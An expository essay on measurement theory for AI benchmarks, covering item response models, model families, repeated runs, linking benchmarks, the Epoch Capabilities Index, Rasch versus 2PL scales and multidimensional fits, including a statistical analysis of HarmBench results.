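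Calibrating separate groups of models and comparing the results is a harder test. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) took 1,000 open-weight models from a public leaderboard, split them randomly into two halves, and calibrated all 14,042 MMLU items separately on each half. The two sets of item difficulties correlated at 0.992. Calibrations on twelve models could not be expected to agree nearly as well. Even the figure of 500 models per half may overstate how much independent evidence there is, because many of the models are related.

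### What counts as one examinee

The thousand models include 869 distinct checkpoints (saved versions of a model) and only 50 combinations of base family and size. Many models on such leaderboards are fine-tunes, which are existing models trained a little further. Fine-tunes of one base model share most of their training data, so they tend to fail the same items. Each random half contains relatives of models in the other half, so the correlation of 0.992 doesn't show that the difficulties would hold for a family absent from both.

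*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* treats this redundancy as harmless for the item parameters. That is true only if relatives of equal ability answer an item independently of each other. Survey statisticians have a formula for what happens when they don't. If each family has m members, and the answers of two equally able relatives to the same item have a correlation ρ, the variance of an estimate is larger than for independent examinees by a factor of

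1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here is the result for 1,000 models in 50 families of 20, with a medium item from the earlier table.

| Correlation ρ between relatives | Independent models that would give the same precision | True standard error of the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 345 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 149 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.31 |

An analyst who counts every row as an independent examinee will report an error of 0.07 in all five cases. With a correlation of 0.3, the true error is 2.6 times as large. Unequal family sizes make the problem worse because the largest families dominate. An item that is unusually hard for a large family will then look hard in general.

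Related models do seem to share patterns of success. *Joint Estimation* plotted models' abilities against their average scores on MMLU's questions about government and politics. The points fell into separate curved bands, one of which consisted mostly of models derived from Mistral. Two models with the same average score could therefore have different abilities depending on their ancestry.

One remedy is to keep only one model per family, but this discards data. Another is clustered bootstrapping, which *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI scores, recommends for AI evaluations. The analyst repeatedly draws whole groups of related answers at random, recalculates the estimate each time and uses the spread of the results as the error. If each group is a model family, the error is based on 50 families instead of 1,000 rows.

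Independence is also in question when one model appears under several prompts or in several agent scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and feeds the results back to it. These rows share a model but can have quite different scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 times on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. Anthropic had reported 65%. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in evaluation settings.

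An examinee is best defined as one version of a model in one fixed setup, including the prompt, sampling settings, tools and any scaffold. Changing any of these creates a new, closely related examinee, but repeating a run with nothing changed does not.

Analysts who want one row per model have to choose among setups. *Messier* (2026), a collection of agent results from many benchmarks, keeps the highest-scoring agent for each model on each benchmark. It fits an item response model to a group of benchmarks only if at least 20 models remain. Taking the best result favours models that people have tried in many scaffolds. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, whichever of five scaffolds it uses. If the five runs are independent, the best of them will score about 56% on average.

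### Several trials per cell

A pupil may remember a question from an earlier attempt, but a language model can answer it again in a fresh session, and its answers can differ if its settings allow some randomness. A cell of the table can then hold a count, such as 3 right answers out of 5, which the item response model treats as the result of five independent attempts, each with probability P of being right.

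Repeated answers from the same models remove only part of the error in an item's estimated difficulty, because each model has lasting peculiarities, such as unusual strength in one topic, that put its true chance on an item above or below what its ability predicts. Suppose that these peculiarities have a standard deviation of 1 logit and that the models' abilities are close to the item's difficulty. Twelve models that answer once each then give a standard error of roughly 0.65. Five answers each reduce it to 0.39, but no number of repeats can bring it below 0.29. Sixty models that answer once each also reach 0.29, with the same total number of answers as twelve models that answer five times each.

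Repeated runs don't add questions. Epoch AI's 16 runs on the 198 items of GPQA Diamond produced 3,168 answers. If these were independent, the standard error of the average would be 0.9 percentage points. Epoch AI reported a standard error of 3 points, which is much closer to the 3.5 points expected from a single run.

### Probabilities in place of right and wrong

On a multiple-choice item, some systems reveal the probability that the model gives to each option. *Joint Estimation* puts the probability of the correct option directly in the cell, so the table can contain 0.62 where it would otherwise contain a 1. If q is the number in a cell, the cell contributes

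q log P + (1 − q) log(1 − P)

to the quantity that the fit maximises. When q is 1 or 0, this is the ordinary log-likelihood of a right or wrong answer. The formula also works for fractions, provided that the average value of q at a given ability equals the P of the 2PL curve. It needs no further assumption about how q is distributed. Models that reveal probabilities and models that don't can therefore share one table, an approach known as fractional-response estimation.

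A probability is less noisy than a single right-or-wrong answer. At P = 0.73, such an answer has a variance of 0.20. In the simulation in *Joint Estimation*, probabilities had a variance of about 0.01 at the same P, so one probability provided about as much information as 20 answers.

The researchers simulated 100 data sets for each of four designs, with 100 models, 100 items and five repeats per cell. Errors were smallest with probabilities from every model, larger with both probabilities and answers from every model, larger still with probabilities from half the models and answers from the other half, and largest with only answers from every model. Adding answers to a table of probabilities made the estimates worse because the method gives a noisy answer the same weight as a precise probability. In a separate experiment that started with 100 models supplying only answers, adding 50 models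 with probabilities improved the item parameter estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with answers.

The size of this advantage depends on the variance the researchers assumed, which they based partly on studies of how much a model's probabilities change when the same query is repeated. Those studies don't measure a model's lasting deviations from the 2PL curve, and measuring each probability more precisely wouldn't remove them. On real tables, 50 extra models with probabilities may well be worth fewer than 100 extra models with answers.

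The researchers then combined two sources of MMLU results and fitted each of its 57 subjects separately. The Open LLM Leaderboard supplied probabilities for 6,465 models, and HELM, a Stanford evaluation project, supplied right-or-wrong answers for 57. The 22 models that appeared in both tended to get higher abilities from HELM's answers than from the leaderboard's probabilities. Much of the gap seems to come from the difference between a probability and a right-or-wrong answer. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 and each of the other three 0.2 will always choose correctly, but its entry in the probability data is only 0.4. When the researchers converted the probabilities into right-or-wrong answers by taking the likeliest option, the average scores came much closer to HELM's. The assumption that both kinds of data follow the same curve is therefore doubtful for these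 sources.

Item uncertainty also mattered in the application. With the item parameters held fixed, the typical standard error of the 22 models' ability estimates was 0.13 using probabilities, 0.50 using HELM's answers and 0.18 using both. Including the uncertainty in the item parameters raised the last figure to 0.24, even though thousands of models had contributed to the calibration.

About a quarter of the items, 3,697 of 14,042, had an estimated discrimination of zero, which leaves their difficulty undefined. In high school mathematics, 121 of 270 items did. The leaderboard recorded the probability of an immediate answer, with no working, which may be why mathematics items separated strong from weak models so poorly. Relying on these probabilities also limits the method's future use, because models that reason before answering do not provide them.

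### Putting separate benchmarks on one scale

Suppose model A scores 80% on benchmark X and model B scores 60% on benchmark Y. If the benchmarks share no items and no model has taken both, we can't tell from the data which model is stronger, because each benchmark's scale has its own arbitrary zero.

Models A and B can be compared through a third model that has taken both benchmarks. Suppose the third model scores 70% on X and 40% on Y, and that all items within a benchmark are Rasch items of equal difficulty. The log-odds of 70% and 40% are 0.85 and −0.41, so Y is 1.25 logits harder than X. Model A, which scored 80% on X, is 1.39 logits above the difficulty of X. Model B, which scored 60% on Y, is 0.41 logits above the difficulty of Y, and therefore 1.66 above the difficulty of X. B is 0.27 logits ahead of A, although its score was 20 points lower.

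That conclusion is fragile. With 100 items in each benchmark, the standard error of the 0.27 is 0.44, and about half of its variance comes from the linking model's two scores. If the linking model is unusually good at the content of Y, Y will look too easy and every model that took only Y will look too weak. Using several linking models from different families reduces both the standard error and this bias. At least two are necessary if the benchmarks may also differ in discrimination, since one model is enough to estimate a shift in the scale but not a stretch.

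Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined how weak real links can be. The evaluator METR has published two versions of its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Seven systems had results on both versions. On a logarithmic scale, the slope between the versions was 1.21 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). A doubling on the old version thus corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, though the interval nearly included an exact doubling.

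Scores from six systems linked MMLU with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.98 in log-odds, which looks like a simple shift in difficulty, but 1.31 in raw percentages. Whether the two tests appear to differ by a constant amount therefore depends on the scale. With so few systems, either comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a departure from a slope of 1 only if the departure was at least about 25%. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure would take 31 shared systems for the METR link and 23 for the MMLU link. Fewer might be enough if they covered the whole range of old scores.

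### Averages in sparse tables

Average scores can rank models in the wrong order when the models have taken different items. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) simulates this for language benchmarks, drug trials, self-driving cars and security products. In the security example, a weak product with an ability of −0.5 faces only easy attacks, and a strong one with an ability of 2 faces mostly hard ones. If the discriminations are 1, the weak product has a 73% chance of success against the easiest attack, with difficulty −1.5, and the strong one has a 50% chance against the hardest, with difficulty 2. Comparing those two percentages would make the weak product look better.

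The simulated tables ranged from complete to 60% full, and Kang compared each estimated ranking with the true one using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when the two orders match exactly.

| Simulated field | Cells filled | ρ for averages | ρ for the 2PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drug trials | 65% | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Self-driving cars | 60% | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Security products | 67% | 0.809 | 1.000 |

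The 2PL results are partly circular. Kang generated the data from the 2PL and then fitted the 2PL, so the fitted model was guaranteed to have the right formula. Each filled cell also held 200 to 1,000 trials, far more than AI benchmarks usually offer. Kang acknowledges that real evaluations need not follow the 2PL. The averages fail on any data with easy and hard items when weak systems skip the hard ones, whether or not the data follow the 2PL. It is not yet known how well the 2PL repairs the ranking on real data. A fairer test would take a complete real table, hide the weak systems' results on hard items, and check how well the fitted 2PL predicts them.

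A correct 2PL adjusts for the difficulty of the items a model took, but it assumes that nobody chose which results to include after seeing them. Suppose a developer tests a model on eight benchmarks, and its performance varies around its general ability with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. If the developer publishes only the four best results relative to difficulty, the model's estimated ability will be about 0.36 logits too high.

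### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known attempt to put many benchmarks on one scale is Epoch AI's, which it calls the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks and infers their relative difficulty from the models that have taken more than one of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which is the 2PL with a whole benchmark in the place of an item:

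expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which corresponds to discrimination in item response theory. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 more on ARC-AGI.

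Epoch AI fits the formula by Markov chain Monte Carlo and lets each benchmark have its own amount of noise. It then stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These two scores have no uncertainty by definition, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. A model enters the index only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near either end give little information about a model's position.

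Using benchmarks as items makes the table much more like that of a school test, with more test-takers than items. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced this approach with a simpler fitting method, covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Each score is an average over many questions, so it is far more precise than a single right or wrong answer. But fewer than one in five cells had a score (1,324 of 6,802).

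Because the index uses benchmark averages, it can't identify bad questions. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence, even though the answers would be the same. They also suspect that their estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks are too high, because few models had done well on them. When a model had several scores under different settings, they took the highest, which introduces the bias towards heavily tested models. They left out results from the many specialised scaffolds for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, partly because a scaffold used on only one benchmark can't link that benchmark to any other.

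Selective reporting is a danger here too, because some scores come from developers' reports. Epoch AI acknowledges that these may be cherry-picked, and it adds results from its own runs and from independent leaderboards, which are published whether or not the model does well. Epoch AI fits all the data together, so a model's estimated score can also change slightly when results for other models are added.

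Two indices built by the same method can still have separate scales. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code for internal use and applied it to about 300 models, mostly from the public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so the scores on Anthropic's version are not directly comparable with those Epoch AI publishes.

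## Is the estimated ability a measurement or only a ranking?

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A later model that scored 170 would lead GPT-5 by as much as GPT-5 leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet only if 20 points meant the same difference in ability everywhere on the scale. Any claim that progress is speeding up or slowing down depends on the same assumption.

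Measurement theorists classify scales by the changes that leave their meaning intact. An ordinal scale gives only an order, so any change that preserves the order is allowed. On an interval scale, differences also have meaning, so only the zero and the unit can change, as between Celsius and Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so one thing can be twice as long as another. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a capability score from an item response model as a hypothetical example of an interval scale. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) derives an item's difficulty from its description length under a reference language model, and looks for signs of a ratio scale. If the scale is a ratio scale, abilities computed with different reference models should be proportional, like temperatures in kelvin and rankine, but so far this check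 is only preliminary.

### Two schools

Rasch analysts treat the Rasch model as a requirement that answers must meet before the result counts as a measurement. If an item doesn't fit, they drop or rewrite it because they think it measures something else. Benjamin Wright of the University of Chicago became the leading advocate of this view in the English-speaking world. Other analysts treat the models as descriptions and pick whichever fits the answers best. Given three items with discriminations of 0.5, 1 and 2, they would keep all three and weight them with the 2PL, while a Rasch analyst would want items with similar discriminations, even if that meant discarding informative ones.

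The statistician Harvey Goldstein objected in 2012 that the Rasch literature insists on a single dimension in every application. Linacre and Fisher, in *Harvey Goldstein's Objections to Rasch Measurement*, replied that anyone who speaks of more or less of something already treats it as a single dimension. This is a fair point about how people talk, but no reason to think that the answers to a particular benchmark reflect one dimension.

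### Why the total score is enough only under the Rasch model

Under the Rasch model, as the three-item example showed, the number of right answers carries all the information that a row of answers gives about ability. Conversely, if the total carries all that information, the items must follow the Rasch model. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) proves this converse, assuming local independence.

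Take two items, j and k, and two rows of answers that agree on every other item. In one row the examinee solves j and misses k, and in the other the examinee solves k and misses j. The totals are equal. If the total carries all the information, knowing which of the two rows occurred can't help anyone estimate ability, so the ratio of their probabilities must be the same at every ability. Local independence makes each row's probability a product over items. The shared items cancel from the ratio and leave

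(P_j / (1 − P_j)) ÷ (P_k / (1 − P_k)) = a constant

The left side is the odds of solving j divided by the odds of solving k. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference, so the log-odds on j and k stay the same distance apart at every ability. This holds for any pair of items, so the log-odds on all items rise and fall together. If we use the log-odds of solving one chosen item as the ability scale, θ, then the log-odds of solving any other item is θ minus a number b specific to that item, which is the Rasch formula. The single ability and the logistic curve both follow from the total being enough, so the proof doesn't need to assume them.

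Suppose the Rasch model fails because two 2PL items, both with difficulty 0, have discriminations of 2 and 1. An examinee at θ = 0 is equally likely to solve only the first or only the second, but an examinee at θ = 2 is 7.39 times as likely to solve only the first as only the second. Which item was solved is therefore evidence about θ, but the total score omits it because both patterns give a total of 1.

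This is why treating average accuracy as a full summary of ability amounts to assuming the Rasch model. Truong and colleagues find faulty questions by looking for items that contradict this assumption. A researcher can still report average accuracy without a theory of ability, as the share of these particular questions that a model got right. A reader makes the assumption when they treat the average as a measure of an ability that would show up on other questions.

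### Comparisons that don't depend on the items

Under the Rasch model, the ratio of two examinees' odds of answering correctly is the same on every item, because the difficulty cancels. Rasch called this property specific objectivity. Likewise, the ratio of the odds on two items is the same for every examinee.

Under the 2PL, the difficulty still cancels but the discrimination doesn't. The odds ratio becomes exp(a(θ₁ − θ₂)), so it depends on the item. A 1-logit gap multiplies the abler examinee's odds by 1.65 on an item with a discrimination of 0.5 and by 7.39 on an item with a discrimination of 2.

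The loss is smaller in practice, because an analyst with well-estimated discriminations can still use the 2PL to place examinees who took different items on one scale, as with the Rasch model.

### Additive conjoint measurement

Physical quantities such as weight get their scales from an operation that combines objects. In *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, Perline, Wright and Wainer give the example that two lumps of clay joined into one weigh as much as the two lumps separately. Nobody can join the abilities of two language models in this way. In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed that an interval scale is possible without such an operation if two factors jointly produce an outcome and their effects are additive. They called this additive conjoint measurement.

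For a benchmark, the two factors are the model and the item, and the outcome is the probability of success. Suppose each model has an ability θ, each item has an easiness e (the negative of difficulty), and success becomes more likely as θ + e increases. Three models and three items then give this grid.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | θ_A + e₁ | θ_A + e₂ | θ_A + e₃ |
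| Model B | θ_B + e₁ | θ_B + e₂ | θ_B + e₃ |
| Model C | θ_C + e₁ | θ_C + e₂ | θ_C + e₃ |

Two models' sums in any column differ only by their abilities, so every item must rank the models in the same order. Measurement theorists call this condition single cancellation. It fails when one model beats another on mathematics items but loses to it on coding items.

Double cancellation concerns distances. Suppose that A is more likely to succeed on item 2 than B is on item 1, and that B is more likely to succeed on item 3 than C is on item 2. In the additive grid this means

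θ_A + e₂ > θ_B + e₁

θ_B + e₃ > θ_C + e₂

Add the two inequalities. Both sides now contain θ_B and e₂, and cancelling them leaves

θ_A + e₃ > θ_C + e₁

The increase in easiness from item 1 to item 2 is larger than the increase in ability from A to B, and the increase in easiness from item 2 to item 3 is larger than the increase in ability from B to C. The total increase in easiness is therefore larger than the total increase in ability, so A must be more likely to succeed on item 3 than C is on item 1. If the observed probabilities are in the opposite order, no choice of abilities and easiness values can reproduce them, whatever the shape of the curve.

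When the cancellation conditions hold, along with technical conditions that can't be tested on a small grid, abilities and difficulties lie on interval scales with a common unit. The Rasch model is the case in which the additive quantity is the log-odds.

### What the 2PL loses and what it keeps

Here are the success probabilities of three models with abilities 0, 1 and 2 on three 2PL items. The items have difficulties of 2, 0.75 and 0.25, and the third has twice the discrimination of the other two.

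| | Item 1 (a = 1) | Item 2 (a = 1) | Item 3 (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Model B | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Model C | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

Model A scores higher on item 2 (0.32) than model B does on item 1 (0.27), and B scores higher on item 3 (0.82) than model C does on item 2 (0.78). Double cancellation therefore requires A to score higher on item 3 than C does on item 1, but A scores 0.38 and C scores 0.50. The step from one model to the next counts for more on item 3 than on the other items, so the items have no common unit.

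Every column still ranks the models A, B, C from weakest to strongest. Any 2PL with positive discriminations guarantees an order of models, because more ability always means better odds of a correct answer. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that the distances in a 2PL fit come from the formula and the conventional unit that the analyst chose, while a Rasch scale that passes the test gets its distances from the data. Members of the descriptive school reply that a well-fitting 2PL ability is good enough for ranking and selecting, and that forcing all discriminations to be equal discards real information about the items.

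### Why AI systems can be tested and people can't

The cells of the grid are probabilities, and nobody can observe the probability that a particular person will solve a particular item. Estimating it would take many independent attempts, but people remember the item and get tired. Perline and colleagues wrote in 1979 that this was clearly impossible, and used a substitute. They treated 490 released convicts as examinees and nine yes-or-no facts about each, such as whether the person had a job, as items. They then grouped people with the same total and used the share of each group that had a characteristic as its probability. This is legitimate only if people with equal totals have equal ability, which is true only if the Rasch model already holds.

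A computer search for the best additive scale produced ability estimates that correlated at 0.997 with the Rasch estimates. But six of the nine items failed a test of whether their difficulty was the same for low and high scorers, so a correlation this high is weak evidence for an interval scale.

The psychologist Joel Michell called psychometrics a pathological science because it assumes that mental attributes are quantities and never seriously tests the assumption. Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, replied that researchers do test item response models, and often reject them. The tests are indirect, because a bad fit could come from a wrong curve or a second ability rather than the lack of a quantity. Conjoint measurement constructs a scale from observed relations, whereas item response theory assumes an unseen quantity and checks what would follow.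 Borsboom and Mellenbergh added that these relations hold between expected values, which can't be observed. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) concedes that fitting a Rasch model doesn't automatically give a conjoint scale, but maintains that it could in principle.

Language models remove much of this obstacle, because an evaluator can repeat an item hundreds of times at a temperature above zero and estimate the probability of a right answer directly from the share of right answers. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gives some evidence that such estimates stabilize. It randomly split 50 answers by Qwen3-8B to each item of six benchmarks into two halves. On all six benchmarks, the mix of answers to an item became more similar between the halves as the sample drawn from each half grew from 5 answers to 25.

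### The test and how to read it

Stanford AIMS Lab describes a test that separates the additive structure from the logistic curve:

1. Run every model on every item many times and record the share of right answers in each cell.
2. Give each model an ability and each item a difficulty, and plot the shares against θ − b. Fit the curve that comes closest to the points without ever falling, whatever its shape. Statisticians call this isotonic regression.
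3. Adjust the abilities and difficulties to improve the fit, and repeat until nothing changes.
4. Compare the remaining errors with those that chance alone would produce from that number of runs.
5. Fit the 2PL as well, and check whether separate discriminations are really needed.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The Rasch model fits to within sampling error | An interval scale, and a total score that is enough |
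| The Rasch model fits badly, but one free curve fits | An interval scale, but a total score that loses information |
| No single curve fits, but all items rank the models alike | A ranking only |
| Models change places from item to item | Not even a single ranking |

A simpler check, which Perline and colleagues used, is to count how many of the table's three-by-three grids violate double cancellation. A table of 12 models and 30 items contains 893,200 such grids. A table can pass this check without being additive, so a low count is weaker evidence of additivity than a good fit by a single curve.

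Either check needs many runs. In the 2PL grid above, confirming that 0.32 exceeds 0.27 at the 5% level takes about 590 runs per cell, and confirming that 0.82 exceeds 0.78 takes about 760. A full-sized table can need fewer runs because it pools many comparisons, but most evaluations make only a handful, which is too few.

The result of an additivity test applies only to the models and items tested. A pass means little if the analyst got it by deleting items that didn't fit, because enough deletion can make even random noise look additive. Additivity also doesn't show that the scale measures the intended ability. If a coding benchmark consists of problems copied from the web, its scores could be perfectly additive and still measure how much each model has memorised.

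Another difficulty is that the distances in a Rasch scale come entirely from the examinees' inconsistency. If chance played no part, an examinee would solve every item below its ability and fail every item above it, so the answers would show only the order of examinees and items. Critics call this dependence on inconsistency the Rasch paradox. Michell (2014), in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*, argues against the psychometrician Klaas Sijtsma that the paradox is genuine.

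Language models often get the same result on every run of a problem, which can make it hard to estimate the distances between their abilities. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems at a temperature of 0.3. The average model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. Some of these model-problem pairs are less extreme than they look, since a model with a 90% chance of passing a problem passes five runs in a row 59% of the time. Still, only the pairs between the extremes carry much information about distances, and there may be few of them. Raising the temperature would create more, but it would also change the system being measured.

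### What repeated runs have shown so far

None of the studies with repeated runs has carried out the full test, but two compared the Rasch model with the 2PL. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* did so on 25 benchmarks using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The criterion favoured the Rasch model on 21 of them. On multiple-choice benchmarks, both the curve and the comparison allowed for guessing. This is weaker support for equal discriminations than it seems, because the penalty for each extra parameter is roughly 6 to 12 points on tables of this size, while a useless parameter improves the fit by only about 1 point on average. The criterion can therefore easily favour the Rasch model even when discriminations differ moderately.

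The number of runs also seems to matter. Eight of the benchmarks are in mathematics. Four of these had 8 runs per item for each model, and the Rasch model did better on three. The other four had 32 runs per item, and the 2PL did better on three and practically tied on the fourth (1,362 against 1,358, where lower is better). This suggests that the discriminations do differ and that more data reveals the differences. The researchers preferred the Rasch model anyway, because their 2PL fits had not converged properly. That is a good reason to use the Rasch difficulties, but it isn't evidence that the scale is additive.

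*HoF-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities built by the security company AISLE, had ten language models scan for each vulnerability four times. Giving each vulnerability its own discrimination, as the 2PL does, didn't improve predictions (a difference of 5.6 in favour of the Rasch model, with a standard error of 6.3). But both the Rasch model and the 2PL predicted far better once the researchers let each language model's four results on a vulnerability be more alike than independent draws. If the scans were independent, each pair of language model and vulnerability has its own chance of success that θ − b doesn't capture, which would be a violation of additivity that the 2PL can't represent either. If the scans influenced one another, for example through cached results, the similarity isn't evidence of such a violation. The counts can't distinguish these explanations,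 so the lack of any gain from the 2PL doesn't settle whether the scale is additive.

### Additive scores without the logistic curve

Conjoint measurement does not specify the shape of the curve, and Robertson (2025), in *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, found scores that are roughly additive without a curve. The scores require no answer key. A judge model reads two responses and decides whether they came from the same AI agent. An agent's score on an item, from −1 to 1, is how reliably the judge can tell its responses from other agents' responses. Robertson scored about 30 agents, some deliberately lazy or misleading, on summaries, translations and peer reviews.

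The test uses rectangles of two agents and two items. If scores are additive, the gap between the two agents is the same on both items, so the difference between the gaps is zero. The table shows the median size of the observed difference between the gaps.

| Task | Raw scores | After the logistic transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.129 | 0.438 |
| Translations | 0.150 | 0.479 |
| Peer reviews | 0.080 | 0.588 |

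The raw scores are clearly not random, since unstructured scores with the same spread would give a median of about 0.42. Comparing the columns is less fair, because mapping scores from −1 to 1 onto log-odds at least doubles every difference, which accounts for part of the gap. A better comparison is how well each version predicts hidden scores. On the summaries, the typical error was 0.121 for the raw additive model, 0.122 for a free increasing curve and 0.123 for the Rasch curve. The logistic curve is therefore unnecessary here, though these results don't show that it does harm.

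Robertson's results also illustrate that additivity does not guarantee validity. Peer reviews had the smallest typical violation of additivity, yet their average scores ranked an honest agent above a problematic one only about 65% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and the figure for the summaries was 97%.

### Equal accuracy, different ability

Jo and Wilson warn in *Position* that evaluators who adopt item response theory to save on test questions may not notice that they have changed what "capable" means. Most AI evaluations tacitly follow classical test theory, in which a score is a true value plus random error, and a model's capability is its expected accuracy on the kind of question the benchmark contains. In item response theory, capability is instead a parameter in a fitted formula. Under the 2PL, two models with the same accuracy on the same items can receive different abilities,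 as the three-item example showed.

In their own experiment, seven open-weight models answered several wordings of each question in eight tasks. Accuracy and ability mostly ranked the models alike, but one Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks and a lower ability on one of them, sarcasm recognition, because the sarcasm questions were easier. This difference is less troubling if the two tasks share a scale, since the method is meant to adjust for difficulty. It is harder to defend giving different abilities to two models that answered the same questions and got the same number right, because they are equally useful to a company whose work resembles the benchmark.

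Defenders of item response theory can reply that accuracy isn't neutral either. It weights every item equally, so it depends on which questions the benchmark's developers collected, and using it to summarize ability assumes the Rasch model. The assumptions of item response theory are at least explicit, and an analyst can check them against the answers. An analyst can also convert an ability back into an expected accuracy by averaging P over any calibrated set of items, including a set the language model never took. But when every model has taken the full benchmark, the observed accuracy already estimates the expected accuracy, and the conversion can only add the fitted model's errors.

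Jo and Wilson don't claim that either theory is correct. They ask evaluators to fill in an "Evaluation Card" stating what a higher score means, what structure the tasks have and which sources of variation the evaluation averages over, and to check whether the conclusions hold under another theory. Some researchers would find this excessive for benchmarks used mainly as quick engineering checks. Jo and Wilson answer that users of even a rough check make assumptions about which differences matter, and that people often reuse such scores to make larger claims about progress. They agree with another group of critics that success in real use is the final test. So if accuracy and ability rank two models differently, an evaluator can ask which ranking better predicts performance on the tasks that matter.

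## Do language models have one ability or several?

A fit with a single ability can't describe two language models that are strong in different subjects. The usual formula for two abilities extends the 2PL:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + e)))

A two-dimensional item response model gives each language model two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and gives each item an easiness e and a separate discrimination for each ability. Suppose θ₁ is mathematics and θ₂ is law, and model A has abilities of 2 and 0 while model B has 0 and 2. On a mathematics item with discriminations of 1 and 0 and an easiness of 0, A has an 88% chance of success and B has 50%. On a law item with the same easiness and the discriminations swapped, B has 88% and A has 50%.

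### Looking for a second ability

If one ability accounts for everything the items have in common, only noise should remain after the analyst subtracts the fitted probability P from each answer (1 or 0). The analyst checks whether these differences, called residuals, are correlated between items across models.

*Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from Web of Lies, a set of 250 yes-or-no puzzles about who is telling the truth. A model called BgGPT solved all 122 puzzles whose answer is "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer is "No". Hebrew-Gemma did exactly the opposite. One ability can't produce this pattern. Both models scored about 50%, so a fit with one ability and equally difficult items gives each of them about a 50% chance on every puzzle. BgGPT's residuals are then about +0.5 on every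 "Yes" puzzle and −0.5 on every "No" puzzle, and Hebrew-Gemma's are the reverse.

Most patterns are fainter, and the correlation between any two items is too noisy to show them. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed 398 items from HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests. With 81 models, about 4,000 of the 79,003 pairs of items would have correlations beyond ±0.22 by chance, even if all the items were unrelated.

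Factor counting uses all the correlations together. Suppose that models' scores on two mathematics benchmarks correlate at 0.8, their scores on two law benchmarks also correlate at 0.8, and each mathematics benchmark correlates at 0.3 with each law benchmark. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most across models. Its eigenvalue, the amount of variation it captures, is 2.4 out of a total of 4 (one for each benchmark), or 60%. The second component, the mathematics scores minus the law scores, has an eigenvalue of 1.2, and the other two have 0.2 each. In parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, the analyst generates random tables of the same size and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed those from the random tables.

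The analyst can also fit the table with one, two, and three abilities and compare how well each fit predicts hidden answers. A common measure is log loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the fit gave to the answer that occurred. Lower is better, and guessing 50% every time gives 0.693.

Stewart and colleagues used both methods on HarmBench. Several eigenvalues exceeded the cutoff from random data, whereas a single ability would have produced only one. They then hid a fifth of the answers in each of five rounds.

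| Fit | Log loss on hidden answers |
|---|---|
| One ability, 2PL | 0.470 |
| One ability, Rasch | 0.330 |
| One ability, 3PL | 0.322 |
| Two abilities, 2PL | 0.287 |
| Three to ten abilities, 2PL | 0.282 to 0.285 |
| Three abilities, items assigned in advance | 0.258 |
| Seven abilities, items assigned in advance | 0.255 |

The first row is a poor baseline. The 2PL contains the Rasch model as a special case, so its much worse result suggests that the estimation went badly. The fair baseline is 0.322, and models with several abilities still do clearly better than that.

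The three assigned abilities correspond to HarmBench's categories: direct harmful requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The abilities for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79. The copyright ability correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60, probably because reproducing a song lyric depends on what a model has memorised as well as its willingness to refuse. Without the copyright items, two abilities had a smaller advantage over one (0.278 against 0.293), though the advantage appeared in all five splits.

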